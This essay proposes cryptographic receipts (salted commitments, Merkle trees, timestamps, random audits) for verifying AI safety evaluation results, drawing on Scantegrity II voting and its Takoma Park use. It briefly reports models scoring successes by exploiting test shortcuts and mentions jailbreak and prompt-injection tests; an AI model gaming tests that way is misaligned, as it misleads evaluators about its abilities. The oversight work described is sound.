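# Receipts for AI safety evaluations: checking that reported results were not altered while the transcripts stay private

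## What a lab reports and how a record can be fixed without showing it

A safety evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, such as a willingness to help a user plan an attack. AI developers, or labs, run many of these tests before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, a long document released with the model. Most of the results are percentages. The transcripts, which contain the prompts the model received and everything it wrote and did in response, stay inside the company, so a reader who doubts a percentage usually cannot check it.

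Elections pose a similar problem, since voters want to know that officials recorded their ballots correctly, but the ballots have to stay secret. The voting system Scantegrity gives each voter a receipt for checking this without revealing the vote. A similar receipt for a safety evaluation would let its holder check that the lab counted a particular test result and that nobody has changed it, while the text of the test stayed private. The holder still couldn't tell from the receipt whether the lab left out other tests, tested a different model from the one it named, or used a test that doesn't measure what the lab says it measures.

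### From a test item to a percentage

Suppose a lab wants to know how often its new model helps with requests that it should refuse. The lab writes 2,000 test items, each with a request and a note on what would count as helping. Item 1,207 is a request to get into a hospital's patient database. The lab's software, called the harness, passes the request to the model and gives it tools, such as a command line on a practice network. The model types commands, reads the results, and eventually stops. The transcript is the full text of the attempt, including prompts, outputs and tool actions.

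A grader then reads the transcript and gives a verdict. The grader can be a person or a program, and is often another language model with written instructions. Here the model got into the database, so the verdict is a fail. The lab files a record containing the transcript, the test item, the verdict and identifying details such as the model version and the date. After 2,000 attempts, the lab counts 60 failures, or 3%.

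Suppose the lab wants to publish a lower failure rate. Someone changes 40 of the 60 failing verdicts to passes, including number 1,207, so the system card reports 1%.

An outsider who wanted to check a lab's results would have only a description of the test items, perhaps a few excerpts that the lab chose, and verdicts reported as totals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a fair sample of what a large lab publishes. One of its tests uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse. OpenAI describes the test items in a paragraph, as a fixed set of hostile prompts on biological, violent and cybersecurity subjects that attacker models generated. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI reports the share of attacks that the model refused, with a 95% confidence interval. For some other tests it gives figures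 without an interval, such as a rise from 96.23% to 99.79% in resistance to malicious instructions hidden in third-party content.

The confidence interval doesn't expose the false result, because it takes the verdicts as given and measures how far the result might have moved by chance. Around the false 1%, it would run from roughly 0.6% to 1.5%, which looks credible but is far from the true rate.

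Labs and evaluators also change results for good reasons, which makes dishonest changes harder to spot. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health-related conversations, to correct for a misconfiguration. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a larger revision. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a human about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and when METR discounted those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A checking scheme should allow this kind of regrading but let outsiders see that a verdict changed, so that the lab has to explain why.

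### Why labs keep the transcripts

Publishing all 2,000 transcripts, the obvious remedy, would do harm. The transcript of a successful jailbreak contains a working jailbreak, and a transcript in which a model breaks into a computer shows how to do it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that a model from the AI developer Anthropic had found thousands of serious software flaws, but they withheld almost all the details because over 99% of the flaws still had no patch.

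Publishing a test item such as number 1,207 also makes it much less useful to the lab. Once the item is on the internet, it can enter the next model's training data, or a model with a browser can look it up. A good score may then reflect memory or a search rather than ability. OpenAI calls this contamination and advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks.

Personal data is another reason to keep transcripts private. OpenAI derived several of the Astra test sets from production data, which comes from people's use of its products, and the subjects include self-harm and eating disorders. Removing names from these conversations wouldn't necessarily make them safe to publish.

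Trade secrets are the hardest reason for outsiders to judge. A transcript can expose the harness and the model's step-by-step reasoning, and a competitor could learn from both. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo, another outside evaluator, access to reasoning traces since GPT-5. But its list of the details that evaluation reports should contain is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". That proviso is reasonable, but a lab that had altered 40 verdicts could also use it to keep its transcripts private.

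### Commitments and salts

A commitment is a short value that the lab computes from a message and publishes. It lets the lab fix the message now and show it later, or never. The commitment must be *hiding*, so that nobody can learn the message from the published value, and *binding*, so that the lab cannot later produce a different message that fits the same value.

The usual construction relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of fixed length (256 bits, for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, which people call its hash. A file that differs by one comma gives a string with no visible relation to the first. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file. To commit to a message, the lab picks a long random number, called the salt, and publishes

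c = H(salt, message)

where H is the hash function and the salt and the message go into it one after the other. To open the commitment, the lab reveals the salt and the message. Anyone can then recompute c and compare.

Without the salt, an outsider could recover every verdict. Suppose the lab commits to each verdict by hashing only the word "pass" or "fail". The outsider can hash both words, see which result matches the value for number 1,207, and use the same two hashes to identify the other 1,999 verdicts. With a secret 256-bit salt, the outsider would also have to guess the salt, which has 2^256 possible values.

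Each record needs its own salt. If the lab used one secret salt for all the verdicts, the published values would form two groups of identical strings, one of 1,940 and one of 60, and it would be fairly obvious which group was the failures. The lab would still need salts if it committed to whole records instead of bare verdicts, because many passing transcripts are probably short refusals in stock phrases, and somebody who knew the test item could guess the rest of the record.

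Anthropic already uses commitments for a different purpose. Carlini and colleagues published hashes of documents about flaws they could not yet describe, using SHA-3, a newer hash function. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document once the disclosure process had finished, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to whoever was affected. They mention no salt, and they probably don't need one, since a technical report on an unknown flaw is too long and particular to guess. They say the hiding property depends on *pre-image resistance*, the difficulty of working back from a hash to its contents, and that binding follows for similar reasons. Strictly, binding needs *collision resistance*, which means that nobody can find two different messages with the same hash. The committing party can choose both messages, so it has more freedom than an outsider trying to reverse one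 given hash.

In a footnote, the same authors concede that a commitment proves nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty". If the invented lab commits to each record as soon as the grader has finished, all 60 failures are fixed and the lab can no longer open number 1,207 as a pass. But if somebody changes the 40 verdicts before the lab commits, it commits to false verdicts and every opening still checks out.

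### A tree of four records

The lab could publish 2,000 commitments separately, or combine them in a Merkle tree and publish a single value. With the tree, the lab can still prove that any one record is included.

In a small example of the method, four records have the commitments 12, 45, 83 and 27. A toy rule replaces the hash function. It combines two numbers by adding three times the left one to seven times the right one and keeping the last two digits.

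- 12 and 45 give 36 + 315 = 351, so 51.
- 83 and 27 give 249 + 189 = 438, so 38.
- 51 and 38 give 153 + 266 = 419, so 19.

```
            19
          /    \
        51      38
       /  \    /  \
     12   45  83   27
```

The lab publishes only the root, which is the number at the top, 19. Someone who has the third record and its salt can check whether the root covers that record. The holder first computes the record's commitment, 83, without the lab's help. The lab then supplies two numbers, 27 and 51, and says on which side each belongs. These two numbers are the inclusion proof. The holder combines 83 with 27 to get 38, then 51 with 38 to get 19, which matches the published root. The other three records stay private because the holder sees only the commitment to one of them and a combination of the commitments to the other two, and the salts protect both.

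If somebody had altered the verdict in the third record, its commitment would be different, say 84. The same two steps would then give 41 and 40, and 40 is not the root.

Doubling the number of records adds one layer to the tree and one hash to the proof, so proof length grows with the logarithm of the number of records. For 2,000 records, a proof needs 11 hashes, because 2^10 is only 1,024 and 2^11 is 2,048. With SHA-256, each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 352 bytes. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a log of this kind for the actions of AI agents and measured proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which matches the predicted 14 hashes.

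### Logs, timestamps and random challenges

A root on the lab's own website gives little assurance if the lab can quietly replace it. A public log is a published list that its operator can add to, but nobody can remove or change an entry without being detected. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a set of logs for the certificates that identify websites. The log is itself a Merkle tree, and its operator can give a *consistency proof*, again only a few hashes long, that today's log starts with all of yesterday's entries, unchanged.

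A dishonest operator can still keep two logs and show them to different people. Each log looks consistent on its own, so readers can detect the fraud only by comparing roots. Zhang acknowledges this gap and the more basic problem that the system does not defend against someone with full control of the machine, who can stop the logging program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. A lab has that control over its own computers, so it has to give the root to someone outside the lab before it has a reason to change anything.

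One way to do this is a trusted timestamp. The lab sends the root to an outside service, which adds the current time and digitally signs the two together. The service never sees a transcript. Its signature shows that the records existed by that time, though they may be much older.

The date of a commitment has to come from a source outside the lab. Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard lists software flaws with a hash for each one, and it explains that the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date on which Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. This is probably harmless for software flaws, but it would make the record of an evaluation useless as proof, because a lab could alter its verdicts on Friday and give the new root Monday's date.

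None of these tools catches a lab that altered the verdicts before it committed to them. To catch that, someone with permission to see hazardous or confidential text has to open some of the records and compare the transcripts with the verdicts. This reader will normally see only a sample, and a lab that knew the sample would be records 1 to 100 would make its 40 changes elsewhere. A random challenge prevents this by waiting until the lab has committed and then using a source the lab can neither predict nor control, such as a public lottery draw, to pick the records. Opening 100 of the 2,000 records leaves about a 13% chance of missing all 40 altered ones, and opening 200 leaves about a 1.4% chance.

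If the sample were computed from the root without the lottery, the lab could rig it even though the root looks random, because the lab chooses the salts. It could change one salt, compute the new root, see which records that root would select, and repeat until the sample included no altered records. With a 13% chance of success per try, this would take about eight tries on average, which a laptop could finish in well under a second. Computing the sample from the root is safe only when the chance that a sample misses every altered record is so small that no realistic number of retries would help.

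### If the hash function failed

All of this assumes that nobody can, in practice, find two inputs with the same hash. The toy rule fails this condition because 84 and 98 combine to give 38, just as 83 and 27 do, so a cheating lab could swap both commitments and keep the root at 19. With SHA-256, finding two such inputs should take around 2^128 attempts, which is too many to be feasible. Zhang rightly lists the collision resistance of SHA-256 as an assumption, since confidence in it comes from years of failed attacks rather than a proof. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues described SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, as unbroken.

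On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies write that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are meant to survive attack by quantum computers. Two days earlier, NIST (2026) had said that it remained confident in those standards. The companies name no algorithm and do not mention hash functions, so their statement gives no reason to doubt the hash assumption and no assurance about it either.

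Digital signatures may be at greater risk. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers from a US National Security Agency warning that 256-bit elliptic curves "are likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". This is one cryptography engineer's inference, and the labs have not confirmed it. Hash commitments and Merkle trees don't use elliptic curves, but many digital signatures do, and public logs and timestamp services depend on signatures. Someone who could forge a timestamp service's signature could backdate a root. Valsorda recommends moving to ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard. A cruder protection is for the lab to send the root to many people on the day it computes it, because their saved copies would contradict a backdated root even if signatures could be forged.

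## How Scantegrity's confirmation codes work

If an organisation commits to a false record, only someone who knows what the record should contain can tell. In an election, each voter knows how she marked her own ballot, and Scantegrity lets her compare that with what the officials recorded.

Scantegrity is an add-on for optical-scan voting, in which voters fill in ovals on a paper ballot and a scanner counts the filled ovals. Scanners can fail or run altered software, and a hand recount helps only if nobody has tampered with the ballots in the meantime. *Scantegrity* (Chaum, Essex and colleagues, 2008) described the first version, but Scantegrity II soon replaced it. *Scantegrity II* (Chaum, Carback and colleagues, 2009) gives the full procedure for the new version. The procedure starts before the ballots are printed.

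### From a random code to a public website

The officials first decide how many ballots to print. For every choice on every ballot, a computer generates a random confirmation code of a few letters and digits. An election with four ballots and two candidates needs eight codes:

| Ballot | Alice | Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0001 | K7M | 4TX |
| 0002 | R2D | W9H |
| 0003 | 6PN | C3J |
| 0004 | H8V | M5F |

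Bob's code on one ballot is independent of his code on the next. Before the election, the officials publish commitments to all eight codes and to the candidate each belongs to, so they can't later move 4TX from Bob to Alice.

No single official has this master list. The officials in charge, called trustees, each hold a share of a secret key. The computer can rebuild the list only when a set minimum number of trustees enter their shares, and it wipes its memory after each session.

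A printing service then prints each code inside its oval in "invisible" ink, which is pale yellow on a background of the same pale yellow. When the voter fills in an oval with a special pen, the background turns black at once and the code stands out against it. The code's ink reacts more slowly and turns black after perhaps five to seven minutes. This gives the voter time to copy the code, and anyone who handles the ballot later sees an ordinary black oval. The codes in unmarked ovals stay hidden, so officials can recount the paper ballots by hand without learning any codes.

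A voter who wants a receipt can copy the confirmation code onto a slip at the bottom of the ballot. A poll worker detaches the slip and feeds the ballot into the scanner. The slip has two serial numbers in invisible ink, which the poll worker reveals after the scanner accepts the ballot. The scanner records which ovals are dark and reads the ballot's own number from a barcode, but it never reads the confirmation code.

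Suppose the voter with ballot 0001 marks Bob and copies 4TX. Another voter marks Alice on ballot 0002, a third marks Bob on ballot 0004, and nobody votes on ballot 0003. After the polls close, the trustees rebuild the master list and the computer translates the scanner's marks into codes. The officials post 4TX for ballot 0001, R2D for 0002 and M5F for 0004, along with the result of two votes for Bob and one for Alice. The website doesn't show which candidate any code belongs to.

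For the receipt check, the first voter goes to the website, types in either serial number from her slip, and sees 4TX. If the scanner had misread her mark as a vote for Alice, or if somebody had changed it to one afterwards, the computer would have translated it into K7M and she would have noticed.

A receipt check can't reveal extra ballots that no voter cast. To catch those, poll workers and observers publish the numbers of voted, spoiled and audited ballots, which must add up to the number of ballots used. Receipts also don't protect a contest that a voter leaves blank, because she has no code to copy and somebody could add a mark later. Chaum and his co-authors prefer a version in which the scanner refuses ballots with blanks, and a voter who supports nobody marks a "none of the above" oval with its own code. They admit that this makes voting less convenient.

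### Why a posted code doesn't reveal the vote

The code 4TX is a random string that doesn't depend on Bob, so a neighbour who finds it on the website can't tell which of the two ovals the voter of ballot 0001 marked. Collecting other voters' codes doesn't help him, because every ballot has its own. The voter can't use the receipt to sell her vote either, because she could tell a buyer that 4TX stood beside either Alice or Bob.

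All of this depends on keeping the master list secret. If the minimum number of trustees collude, they can rebuild the list and read every vote whose code is on the website. The Scantegrity paper suggests choosing trustees from competing parties. The trustees' computer must not leak the list, and the printing service must also be trustworthy, because it has to know which code goes beside which name.

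The commitments also have to hide their contents. They stay on a public website, so someone who learned to break them ten years later could still work out how people had voted.

The last big assumption is that nobody can read a code without marking its oval. A poll worker who could read the codes before the election might copy them and match them with the website afterwards. Chaum and colleagues concede that a good enough laboratory test can distinguish almost any two chemicals, so they aim only to make reading the codes impractical. They build each oval from small square tiles with gaps between them, because the two inks would leave a visible edge if they overlapped. They also shift the code left or right at random and spray uneven amounts of a colourless fluorescent ink on top, to make the code harder to read under an ultraviolet lamp. The assumption still covers only voters without special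 equipment in the booth, and it requires that the printed ballots are guarded before election day.

The result itself can also give votes away. If all three voters had chosen Bob, anyone could read their votes from the totals.

If the trustees collude or the computer leaks, voters lose their privacy, but nobody gains a way to change the result undetected. The Scantegrity paper also claims that people could still verify the tally if any cryptographic assumption failed. That seems too strong, because the paper assumes that commitments are binding. Officials who could open a commitment in two ways could reassign the code 4TX to Alice after seeing the votes.

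### The print audit

The receipt check works only if the codes on the paper match the master list. Suppose a dishonest printer puts K7M, which is Alice's code, beside both names on ballot 0001. The voter marks Bob and copies down K7M. An accomplice with access to the scanner's data changes her mark from Bob to Alice, and the computer translates the new mark into K7M. The voter finds K7M on the website and has no sign that the officials counted her vote for Alice.

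Swapping the two codes would be a clumsier fraud, because the printer doesn't know who will get the ballot. If a supporter of Alice got a swapped ballot, she would copy down 4TX, and the accomplice would have to give her vote to Bob to keep her from complaining.

To catch misprints, voters and observers audit unused ballots from the pile by exposing every code. A voter doing this receives a ballot with one of its two serial numbers exposed, marks all the ovals and takes the ballot home. Nobody can vote on it afterwards. After the polls close, the officials open their commitments for that ballot, and the website shows each code with its candidate. In the example, somebody audits ballot 0003 and confirms that 6PN is beside Alice and C3J is beside Bob. Auditors must choose ballots unpredictably from the pile that voters are using.

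The chance of catching a fraud this way depends on how many ballots people audit. If k of N records are wrong and people check c of them at random, the probability that they find at least one wrong record is

1 − C(N−k, c) / C(N, c)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The checkers could pick any of C(N, c) samples, and C(N−k, c) of those contain only correct records. With four printed ballots, one misprint and one audit, the probability is 1 − 3/4, or 25%.

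Larger audits are much more likely to catch bad ballots. Shen (2008), in *End-to-End Verifiability for Optical Scan Voting Systems*, considers 2,000 printed ballots of which 20 are bad. If people audit 1,000 of them, each bad ballot has about an even chance of escaping, and the chance that all 20 escape is less than one in a million. If they audit only 100, the chance that all 20 escape is 36% by the same formula. Auditing half the ballots uses them up, so officials have to print at least twice as many as voters need.

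### The tally check

Voters can confirm that the posted codes are right, but they also need to know that the officials counted them correctly. Publishing the master list would prove this but reveal everybody's vote, so Scantegrity II has the officials prove it with shuffled tables instead.

Each table has three columns. The left column holds all the codes in a random order, and the right column holds the matching candidates' names in a different random order. Between them is a column of marks, in a third order. Secret links connect each code to a row of marks, and each row of marks to a name. A table for the four ballots could look like this, with X for a marked oval:

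```
codes                 marks            names
A  0003 6PN -> 2      1  X -> S        P  Alice
B  0001 4TX -> 6      2  . -> U        Q  Bob
C  0004 H8V -> 7      3  . -> P        R  Alice
D  0002 R2D -> 4      4  X -> V        S  Bob
E  0004 M5F -> 1      5  . -> Q        T  Bob
F  0001 K7M -> 3      6  X -> W        U  Alice
G  0002 W9H -> 5      7  . -> R        V  Alice
H  0003 C3J -> 8      8  . -> T        W  Bob
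```

Before the election, the officials commit separately to every code, name and link. They can't fill in the marks yet because nobody has voted. After the polls close, they publish the middle column, which shows marks in rows 1, 4 and 6, and open the commitments to the three posted codes. Somebody then flips a coin in public.

If the coin lands heads, the officials open the links between the codes and the marks. Anyone can then see that 4TX leads to row 6, R2D to row 4 and M5F to row 1. These are the only marked rows. If the coin lands tails, the officials open the names and the links between the marks and the names. Row 1 leads to Bob, row 4 to Alice and row 6 to Bob, so Bob has two votes and Alice has one, as announced.

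Outsiders can't see the whole path from 4TX to Bob, because the officials never open both halves of the same table. If the coin lands heads, outsiders can follow 4TX to row 6, and if it lands tails, they can follow row 6 to Bob. For an audited ballot such as 0003, however, the officials open the full path, from 6PN through row 2 to Alice. This is safe because no vote depends on that ballot.

Suppose a dishonest official wants to count the first voter's ballot for Alice while leaving 4TX on the website so that the voter won't complain. He moves the mark from row 6 to row 3, which leads to Alice. If the coin lands heads, everyone can see that 4TX leads to an empty row and that row 3 has an unexplained mark. If it lands tails, the marks lead to two votes for Alice and one for Bob, which matches the false result he announced, so nobody detects the fraud.

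A 50% chance of escape is far too high, so the officials prepare several tables for the same ballots, each with its own shuffle, and somebody flips a coin for each one. A cheating official escapes only if the coin lands tails for every table he altered and heads for every table he didn't. Heads on an altered table exposes the misplaced mark, and tails on an unaltered table produces the true result, which contradicts the announced one. With m tables, his chance of escape is therefore one in 2^m, which is one in 1,024 for ten tables and about one in a million for twenty.

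The computing takes little time. Chaum and colleagues simulated an election with 200,000 ballots and 32 contests for the first version of Scantegrity, using an ordinary laptop. Producing the audit data took under four minutes, and checking the tally took under two. Ten tables would probably still take less than an hour.

An earlier design, published by Chaum, Carback and colleagues in 2008 and also titled *Scantegrity II*, used a single table and flipped a separate coin for every row. Each altered row had an even chance of exposure, so an official who altered k rows escaped with probability 1/2^k. This caught large frauds well but leaked information, because an observer who followed the open links could narrow a given code's destination to about half the rows. With one coin per table, the officials reveal nothing beyond the result. But the chance of escape no longer falls as the fraud grows,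 and an official who guesses all the coins correctly can change any number of votes.

The row-by-row method comes from randomized partial checking, a technique that other researchers have since found to be weaker than its designers thought. Khazaei and Wikström (2013) point out in *Randomized Partial Checking Revisited* that whoever checks the open links must also confirm that no two lead to the same place. If the officials had committed to a link from row 6 to V, where row 4 already leads, somebody checking the links one at a time would find two valid votes for Alice and might not notice that nothing leads to W. A print audit of ballot 0001 would expose the bad link, but only if somebody happened to pick that ballot. According to Khazaei and Wikström, Scantegrity's checking procedure had this flaw, and the system had already been used in public elections in Takoma Park. The flaw is easy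 to fix when the officials open a whole side of a table at once, because the checking software only has to confirm that each row appears exactly once.

In *Mirrored Commitment*, Lorek, Yung and Zagórski (2024) list Scantegrity II among the systems that depend on randomized partial checking. They write that the technique's real security is far from the claimed bounds, and they propose a fix. Their criticism concerns the chance of altering k votes undetected, so it applies more directly to the row-by-row design than to the coin for each table.

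### Two routes for a cheat

A dishonest official can cheat without risking detection by the coin flips. If he moves the first voter's mark to Alice in every table and posts K7M in place of 4TX, the codes, marks and names agree however the coins land. Only the voter can expose him, by looking up her ballot and finding K7M instead of the 4TX she saw when she voted.

The formula for the print audit also gives the chance that somebody catches him this way, where N is the number of ballots cast, k is the number he altered and c is the number of receipts that voters check. In an election with 10,000 ballots and a margin of 200 votes, he has to alter about 100 ballots to erase the margin, because moving a vote from one candidate to the other changes it by two. If 100 voters check their receipts, they have a 64% chance of catching him. With 300 checks the chance is about 95%, and with 500 it is over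 99%.

He will naturally choose whichever route is safer for him. The probability of catching him is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

1 − 1/2^m  and  1 − C(N−k, c) / C(N, c)

If 300 voters check their codes and the officials have made only three tables, a cheater has a better chance of escaping detection by gambling on the coin flips (12.5%) than by posting false codes (about 5%). With ten tables, he has a better chance by posting false codes. Adding another ten tables would not lower that chance, because it doesn't depend on the coin flips.

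His better route can change when the fraud is large. If he needs to alter 1,000 of the 10,000 ballots, even 100 receipt checks leave him only about a one in 40,000 chance of escape, so he would prefer to face the coin flips, which give him a one in 1,024 chance with ten tables. The journal paper recommends that officials estimate how many voters will check and set k to half of the smallest margin they might have to certify. They then prepare enough tables to make the coin flips riskier for him than the receipt checks.

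The second formula optimistically assumes that the checked receipts are a random sample. Shen states that before the codes go on the website, a cheat must have no useful way of guessing who will look them up. A poll worker who noticed which voters left their slips empty could pass on their ballot numbers, and an accomplice could alter only those ballots. Voters can make this harder by copying their codes even if they don't plan to check them. They can also give copies of their slips to a campaign group to check for them, since a copy doesn't reveal the vote.

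### What happens when a code is wrong

If the first voter finds K7M on the website instead of 4TX, she has to convince other people that the mistake isn't hers. This was hard to do in the first Scantegrity, and that was its main weakness. Its ballots had ordinary printed letters beside the names, such as A for Bob and B for Alice, in an order that varied from ballot to ballot. A voter could see both letters, so anyone who wanted to discredit the election could vote for A, find A on the website, and falsely claim that it should have been B.

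To settle a complaint like this, the officials had to find the original paper ballot. They placed it in a sleeve that showed only its serial number, to confirm it was the right one, and then moved it to another sleeve that showed the marks but hid the number. They prepared dummy ballots with the same letter marked beside each of the other candidates, put all the sleeves into a lottery-style hopper and tumbled them. When they took the ballots out, everyone could see which letter the voter had marked but not which candidate. The method protects the vote, but officials have to do a lot of work to settle a complaint that is easy to make.

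The visible letters also let someone interfere with a vote by ordering the voter to bring back a receipt with the letter A. She would then have to vote for whichever candidate happened to have that letter. In Scantegrity II, she sees no code until she has chosen a candidate, so nobody can tell her in advance which code to bring back.

Hidden codes let officials easily dismiss most false complaints. When the first voter claims 4TX, the officials open their commitments to the codes for ballot 0001 without revealing which candidate each code belongs to. They find 4TX, although the website showed only K7M. She would almost certainly not know that code unless the pen had exposed it, so her complaint is good evidence that something went wrong. A miscopied or invented code would almost certainly match none of the ballot's codes.

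Chaum and his co-authors consider an election with five candidates and 8,000 possible codes. Someone who has seen one code on a ballot and guesses another has a 4 in 7,999 chance of naming one of the remaining four. If 1,000 people file complaints and all are guessing, the expected number of matches is about 0.5. Chaum's team set a threshold of five matches, which guessing would produce less than 1% of the time. They use a loose bound, and an exact calculation would allow a threshold of four.

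Passing the threshold shows that something is wrong but not who is to blame. A scanner that misread a mark produces the same evidence as an official who changed it. Shen allows for this by adding an expected scanning error rate to the chance of a lucky guess. With 100 complaints and an error rate of one in a thousand, her threshold rises from two matches to three. She would declare the election invalid once the complaints pass the threshold, whereas the journal paper calls for an investigation. An investigation seems wiser, since the scanners' real error rate may be higher than the officials assumed.

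Shen also considers an accomplice who tries to cover up a fraud by hiding honest complaints among false ones. This could help because the number of matches needed to raise the alarm grows with the number of complaints. Without scanning errors, it rises from two among 100 complaints to five among 1,000. Shen's rules limit the damage by accepting complaints only from registered voters and letting each voter dispute only one ballot.

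Officials could delete a vote by listing the ballot as audited. The website would then show every code on the ballot, so the voter couldn't prove that she voted by knowing one. Shen identified this gap in the early design. The two serial numbers on the slip close it, because a poll worker exposes both when somebody votes and only one when somebody audits a ballot. A voter who can give both numbers can prove that she voted. When a voter spoils a ballot, the poll worker shreds it and one half of the slip in front of her and keeps the other half unexposed, so the voter leaves with neither number.

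## What happened when voters could check their codes

Takoma Park, a Maryland city of about 17,000 people, used Scantegrity II to elect its mayor and council on 3 November 2009. The fullest account is *Scantegrity II Municipal Election at Takoma Park*, by Carback, Chaum and colleagues, who built and ran the system. They had an interest in its success, but they report many failures and published the election data for others to check.

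### The checks at Takoma Park

The city recorded 1,728 votes, from about 16% of its registered voters. Voters ranked the candidates for mayor and for one council seat, and could copy their three-digit confirmation codes onto a card. Afterwards people looked up 81 different ballots on the website, about 66 of them (almost 4% of the votes) before the deadline for complaints three days after the vote. That was far below the 31% who had checked in a mock election in April, when people voted for their favourite tree. But according to *Cryptographic voting debuts* (2009), the crucial question beforehand had been whether even 2% would check. The city clerk, Jessie Carpenter, would have liked more people to do so.

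Lillie Coney, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, did the print audit. She picked about 50 unused ballots at random during the day, exposed all their codes and took away signed copies. The codes and candidates on her copies all matched the commitments that the officials opened later.

The city's Board of Elections also asked two outside cryptographers, Ben Adida and Filip Zagórski, to check the published data, and each wrote his own software to do it. The Scantegrity team had prepared 40 sets of shuffled tables, and the audit covered 20 of them, which left a cheat about a one in a million chance of guessing every random choice in the audit. The team derived those choices from the closing prices of the stocks in the Dow Jones index on 6 November, which anyone could look up later. However, exchanges sometimes adjust closing prices afterward, so somebody repeating the calculation might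 get different choices.

In *Takoma Park* (2009), a post on his blog Benlog, Adida asked why voters should trust the official website to do the maths properly. He recomputed the confirmation codes and invited voters to check them on his own site. A second copy of the codes also protects voters if the official website shows them one set and auditors another.

All of this came too late to affect the official result. The Board's chair certified the election on the evening of 5 November, a day before the complaints deadline and four days before Adida and Zagórski reported that the data were correct. The only audit before certification was a hand count of the paper ballots. It added 48 votes to the scanner's total for mayor, because the scanner had missed marks that some voters made outside the ovals. Those marks probably exposed no codes, so a receipt check could not have found the missing votes.

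### What 66 checks were worth

Bruce Williams won the mayor's race by 1,000 votes to 664, a margin of 336. Moving 168 votes to his opponent would have produced a tie. If the 66 people who checked in time were a random sample of voters, the detection formula for receipt checks gives their chance of finding at least one of the altered ballots:

1 − C(1560, 66) / C(1728, 66) ≈ 99.9%

Even if only 2% of voters (35 people) had checked their codes, the chance of catching a cheat would have been about 97%. A cheat who relied on misprinted ballots would have needed to misprint at least about a tenth of the ballots, and Coney's 50 audits had a better than 99% chance of catching that.

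The calculation assumes that the candidate with the most votes wins, but Takoma Park uses instant-runoff voting, in which officials eliminate the weakest candidates and transfer their votes to the voters' next choices. The difference probably matters little here, because Williams had a majority of first choices and officials never needed the lower ones.

The assumption that the voters who checked were a random sample matters more. Absentee ballots, for instance, had no number for looking them up online, so an insider could have altered them without any risk of a receipt exposing the change. The formula also counts every look-up of an altered ballot as a detection, but the voter still has to notice the wrong code and complain. If only one in ten would have done so, the 66 checks were equivalent to about seven, and the chance of catching the fraud falls to roughly 51%.

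Carback and colleagues write that 66 checks were enough to detect, with high probability, any fraud that could have changed the outcome, but they don't show the calculation. The claim seems right for the mayoral race but somewhat overstated for the council races, since each ward had only a fraction of the checkers. In Ward 6 the winner had 138 votes and his opponent 61, so altering 39 ballots would have reversed the result. If the ward had its proportional share of checkers, about eight people, they had around an 83% chance of detecting this.

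### What went wrong

Quite a few voters didn't know that they could check anything, or that they had to copy the codes first, which Carback and colleagues call "a humbling experience". Explanations appeared in the city newspaper, along the queue, in the booth and on the ballot, but some voters told the team that they had skipped the instructions because they "knew how to vote". Later in the day the team began telling people about the codes as they came in, which helped, though some still didn't understand.

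Only one voter complained about a code. He had written down a 0 where the website showed an 8, and he asked for clearer printing next time. He said a less trusting person would have taken the mismatch as proof that somebody had altered his vote. The officials later opened the commitments to the codes on every voted ballot, and both auditors verified them, so the website was almost certainly right.

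The team also made a programming error. After the mock election, they switched from codes of letters and digits to three-digit codes, which should have given 1,000 equally likely possibilities, or about 10 bits of randomness. The new software produced only about 8.5 bits, equivalent to roughly 360 possibilities, and the team noticed too late to restart the printing. A guessed code was therefore nearly three times as likely to support a false complaint. There was only one complaint, so the error did no harm. In a bitter election with hundreds of complaints, officials would have needed more matching codes before they could rule out lucky guesses.

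Voters still seemed happy with the system. As they left, 271 of them filled in a questionnaire with a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Of the 269 who rated the statement that the system was easy to use, 208 (77%) gave it a 6 or a 7. Of the 255 who answered the question about confidence in the system, 189 (74%) gave a 6 or a 7. About 25 people gave the lowest mark on each question, but hardly anybody gave a 2 or a 3, so some of them may have read the scale backwards.

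These answers are weak evidence about checking, because voters gave them as they left the building, before anyone could look up a code. Of the 234 respondents, 163 gave a 6 or a 7 to the statement that online checking increased their confidence, but they were judging the option to check, and most of them presumably never used it.

### The 2011 election and Remotegrity

Takoma Park used Scantegrity II again in November 2011. *Scantegrity Responds to Rice Study* (McBurnett, Carback and colleagues, 2014) describes the results as similar but doesn't give the number of voters who checked their codes.

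The new feature that year let absentee voters send in their votes online. *Remotegrity* (Zagórski, Carback and colleagues, 2013) describes it in detail. Zagórski, an outside auditor in 2009, was now one of the designers. Unlike voting at a polling place, voting from home carries the risk that malicious software on the voter's computer will change her vote, or that officials will change it and blame her computer.

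Under the Remotegrity design, the voter receives two things in the post. One is a ballot with a code for each candidate, and the other is a card with more codes, most of them under a scratch-off surface. She votes in three steps:

1. She types in her candidate's code, along with an authorisation code that she scratches off the card.
2. The officials post her entry on a public website with an acknowledgement code, which she compares with the one printed on her card.
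3. If everything is right, she scratches off a final "lock-in" code and enters it.

The voter's computer can't turn a vote for Bob into a vote for Alice, because it doesn't have the code for Alice. The officials have all the codes, but if they lock in a vote she never made, she can show that the lock-in code on her card is still covered.

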